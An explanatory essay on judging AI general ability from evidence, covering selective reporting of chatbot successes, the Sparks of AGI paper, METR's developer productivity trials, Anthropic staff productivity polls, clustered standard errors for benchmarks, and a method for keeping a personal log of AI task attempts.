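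Anyone who excuses a failure has to give less credit for success on the same task. If a system with general ability miscounts letters 40% of the time and a system without it 50%, a correct count favours general ability by a ratio of only 60 to 50, or 1.2. Believers who dismiss miscounts as a quirk of the input therefore cannot treat the first correct count as strong evidence of general ability. Likewise, sceptics who would have put a correct count down to memorised examples should not treat a miscount as strong evidence against it. Obscure words make a better test, because developers may have trained their models on the words that became famous as tests.

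### The failures nobody posts

People tell their friends about the time a chatbot diagnosed the noise in their car, but rarely mention the four times it was no help. This kind of selection can produce what looks like strong evidence when there is none.

Suppose again that a system would succeed at 60% of some set of tasks if it had general ability, and at 40% if the rival hypothesis were true. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and a failure one of 0.67, so a success and a failure cancel out. A user who tries 40 such tasks and sees 20 successes and 20 failures has learned nothing about which hypothesis is true. If she posts only the successes, a reader who multiplies their likelihood ratios together gets a factor of 3,300 in favour of general ability. If another user with the same results posts only the failures, the reader gets the same factor against it.

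A reader can partly correct for this by asking how probable the post is, instead of how probable the success is. If someone posted the best of ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is over 99% under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio of the post is about 1.006, however good the result looks. But readers seldom know how many attempts there were. An account that reports every attempt is therefore more informative than a much longer collection of highlights.

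### The "Sparks" paper

The best-known attempt to argue for generality from examples is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2023). They had access to an early version of GPT-4 before its release and filled more than 150 pages with examples of what it did. GPT-4 wrote code that drew a recognisable unicorn, although it had learned mainly from text. It worked out how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and proved in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Bubeck and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early and incomplete version of AGI.

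"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" relied on examples for a good reason. The researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training data, so they had to assume it might have seen every existing benchmark. They tried to invent tasks it could not have seen, and they followed up on surprising answers. For instance, after GPT-4 wrote code to draw a unicorn, they deleted the lines for the horn and asked it to put the horn back. A memorized drawing would not have helped much with that task.

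Critics attacked the paper on this point. Gary Marcus objected that nobody can judge how new a task is without seeing the training data, and he thought the paper was closer to a press release than to science. Outsiders could not repeat the experiments because the public never had access to that version of the model. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, also considered the paper public relations presented as research. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. Bubeck and colleagues admitted that their approach was somewhat subjective and informal.

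Bubeck and colleagues gave GPT-4 100 programming problems that the practice site LeetCode had published after the model's main training data ended. GPT-4 solved 38% of them at the first attempt, about the same as the site's human users. This result is better evidence than the unicorn in the same paper because it counts both successes and failures on a fixed set of problems, which the model had probably not seen before.

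The released GPT-4 did less well in outside tests. The engineer Horace He gave it some of the easiest problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, and it solved all ten from before 2021 but none of the ten recent ones. This pattern suggests memorisation rather than general ability, although ten problems of each kind is a small sample and He posted the result informally. The two tests together suggest that GPT-4 could solve some new problems of a standard type, but that memorisation considerably inflated its scores on older ones.

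Bubeck and colleagues also reported failures, which many enthusiastic accounts of the paper left out. On sums such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, GPT-4 was right only 58% of the time when it had to answer at once, but it got them all right when it wrote out the steps. A reader who saw only the first result would take it as evidence that GPT-4 could not do primary-school arithmetic.

### Developers who felt faster

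Observations can also be correlated because of the people who make them. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to find out how much AI tools helped experienced programmers. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract, which describes 16 developers and 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

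| Effect of AI on completion time | |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the trial | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% shorter |
| Forecast by economists | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain. The gap between the developers' impressions and the measured times is much clearer. On a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the developers thought on average that they had taken 80 minutes, but they took 119. They gave that estimate after completing about 15 tasks each on average. Asking 16 more similar developers would have made the average estimate more precise but no more accurate.

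The trial is weak evidence about current tools, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

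By then, selection was distorting the results in the other direction. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks they did not want to do by hand. One said he avoided jobs that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Leaving out a few such tasks can hide a large saving. If AI makes no difference to nine ten-hour jobs but cuts a 20-hour job to two, it saves 16% of the total time, but a study that omits the long job will find no saving. METR therefore thinks the new estimates are probably too low and regards them as very weak evidence of how much the benefit has grown.

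Surveys avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI, but they again rely on people's impressions, which can be wrong. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. Their answers were broadly consistent, and only 3% of respondents gave answers odd enough to discard, but the 2025 trial showed that consistent answers can share an error. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about that trial.

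### Polls inside Anthropic

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used staff opinion as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this argument rested primarily on an internal survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) considered the survey little evidence about the overall risk, citing the small sample, the coarse questions, the way Anthropic had framed them and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

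Later reports from staff pointed to very large gains. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticises Anthropic for seeming to claim a fourfold gain without explaining what that meant or how it had run the survey. Redwood Research still considers a careful staff survey one of the best ways to assess the effect of models that the public can't use, since hardly anyone else has seen them in use.

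The figures were higher still in October 2026, when METR was examining the company. The Indian Express reports that, in informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae (2026) gives the figure as "up to" 12 times, which is a weaker claim. It also reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because one person's productivity gain does not produce an equal gain for the whole company.

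thezvi quotes METR's finding that interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, although they are "challenging to interpret". As with Molly's watch, consistency is not enough. The polls support a doubling only if employees would have been less likely to say "12 times" had AI made a much smaller difference. After the 2025 trial, it is hard to be confident of that. Enthusiastic colleagues who read one another's votes in the same channel could easily produce a high number in either case.

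The change from about 6 to about 12 may be more informative than either number alone. If employees always exaggerated by the same factor, the exaggeration would cancel out and the doubling would be real. But they may exaggerate more as a model becomes more pleasant to use, or as the company talks more about automating research. Anthropic could check by timing a random sample of tasks with and without the newest model, though the developers' reluctance in METR's follow-up suggests that its staff would complain. Discounting the polls doesn't refute METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, because METR had other reasons for that estimate.

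### Benchmark questions as small observations

A benchmark score also adds up many small observations, and these can depend on one another, just as a user's encounters do. A reading test may ask ten questions about each passage. A model that misunderstands the passage can get all ten wrong, so the test provides less information than one with the same number of independent questions.

Clustered standard errors allow for this. A standard error measures how far a score would typically vary if the designers had drawn a different sample of questions. Evan Miller of Anthropic, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), recommends treating questions that share a passage or other source as a cluster and calculating

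SE² = s̄(1 − s̄)/n + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is 1 if the model answers question i correctly and 0 otherwise, s̄ is the average score, and n is the number of questions. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same cluster. The first term is the usual formula for independent questions. The second term is positive if the model tends to get questions in a cluster right or wrong together.

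In the smallest possible example, a test has two passages with two questions each, and a model gets both questions right on one passage and both wrong on the other. The first term is 0.25/4, or 0.0625. Each of the four ordered pairs contributes 0.25 to the sum, so the second term is 1/16, also 0.0625. The total is 0.125, which is what the usual formula gives for two independent questions, because the four answers amount to two observations.

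A more realistic test might have 100 passages with ten questions each. If a model's answers within a passage have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 questions give about as much information about its accuracy as 270 independent ones.

| Method | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all questions as independent | 1.4 points | 67.2% to 72.8% |
| Cluster by passage | 2.8 points | 64.5% to 75.5% |

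Miller found that on some popular benchmarks the clustered standard error was more than three times as large as the simple one. On a leaderboard that ignores clusters, a three-point lead can therefore look established when it may well be chance. METR resamples whole families of related tasks for the same reason.

As with METR's time horizons, a comparison between two models can be more precise than their separate standard errors suggest, because the models tend to get many of the same questions wrong. In the example above, each model's score has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the two models took separate tests, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 3.9 points. If they took the same test and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would be 2.8 points.

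Benchmark designers have an advantage over casual users because they can add passages unrelated to the old ones, so 1,000 passages give more information than 100. But the method corrects only for clusters that the analyst knows about. If developers have trained a model on the format of the whole test, every question shares the same error, and grouping the questions by passage will not reveal it. The confidence interval can then be narrow even though the test is measuring something other than the intended ability.

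### A log that a careful observer could keep

People who want to learn from daily use can apply the same rules with a notebook. The main rule is to write each entry before the attempt, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a success was surprising or a failure expected. The entry should name the task, the exact model and the tools it can use, and give two probabilities of success, one assuming general ability and one assuming memorised skills. After the attempt, the observer adds the result, the number of tries and the measured time in minutes.

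Each entry also needs a group, so that near-repetitions do not count several times. A week's entries might look like this.

| Task | Group | If general | If memorised | Result | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat nine feuding relatives at three tables | planning | 70% | 40% | success | 1.75 |
| Do the same for eleven relatives | planning | 65% | 35% | success | 1.86 |
| Play a card game invented at dinner without breaking its rules | new rules | 60% | 30% | failure | 0.57 |
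| Summarise *Pride and Prejudice* | well-known texts | 98% | 98% | success | 1.0 |
| Find the mistake in a neighbour's knitting pattern | checking | 50% | 25% | success | 2.0 |

Multiplying all five factors gives 3.7. A cautious observer who counts only the first entry in each group gets 2.0, so a sceptic who started at odds of 1 to 100 would move to 1 to 50. This change is small, even though four of the five tasks succeeded, because a system with memorised skills could often do most of those four too. The summary of the novel provided no evidence. Doing fewer summaries and inventing more card games would make the next week more informative, whatever the results.

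The observer should not simply multiply the factors from many weeks, because they are not independent when one person chooses all the tasks and judges all the answers. The observer can reduce this dependence by taking tasks from people in other jobs and by asking someone else to mark the results without knowing which model produced them. The observer can also use the log to check the probabilities. If the system succeeds at only a third of the tasks rated at 70% under one hypothesis and 40% under the other, both estimates were too high, and perhaps neither hypothesis describes the system well.

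Two people who disagree about AI can fill in the probability columns separately. If their numbers differ, the difference is a candidate for the kind of adversarial collaboration that Kahneman promoted. If their numbers match, each result should multiply both people's odds by the same factor. For example, a week of results that doubles the odds that a system has general ability moves a sceptic from 1:1,000 to 1:500 and an undecided friend from 1:1 to 2:1. They still disagree, but only because they started from different odds.
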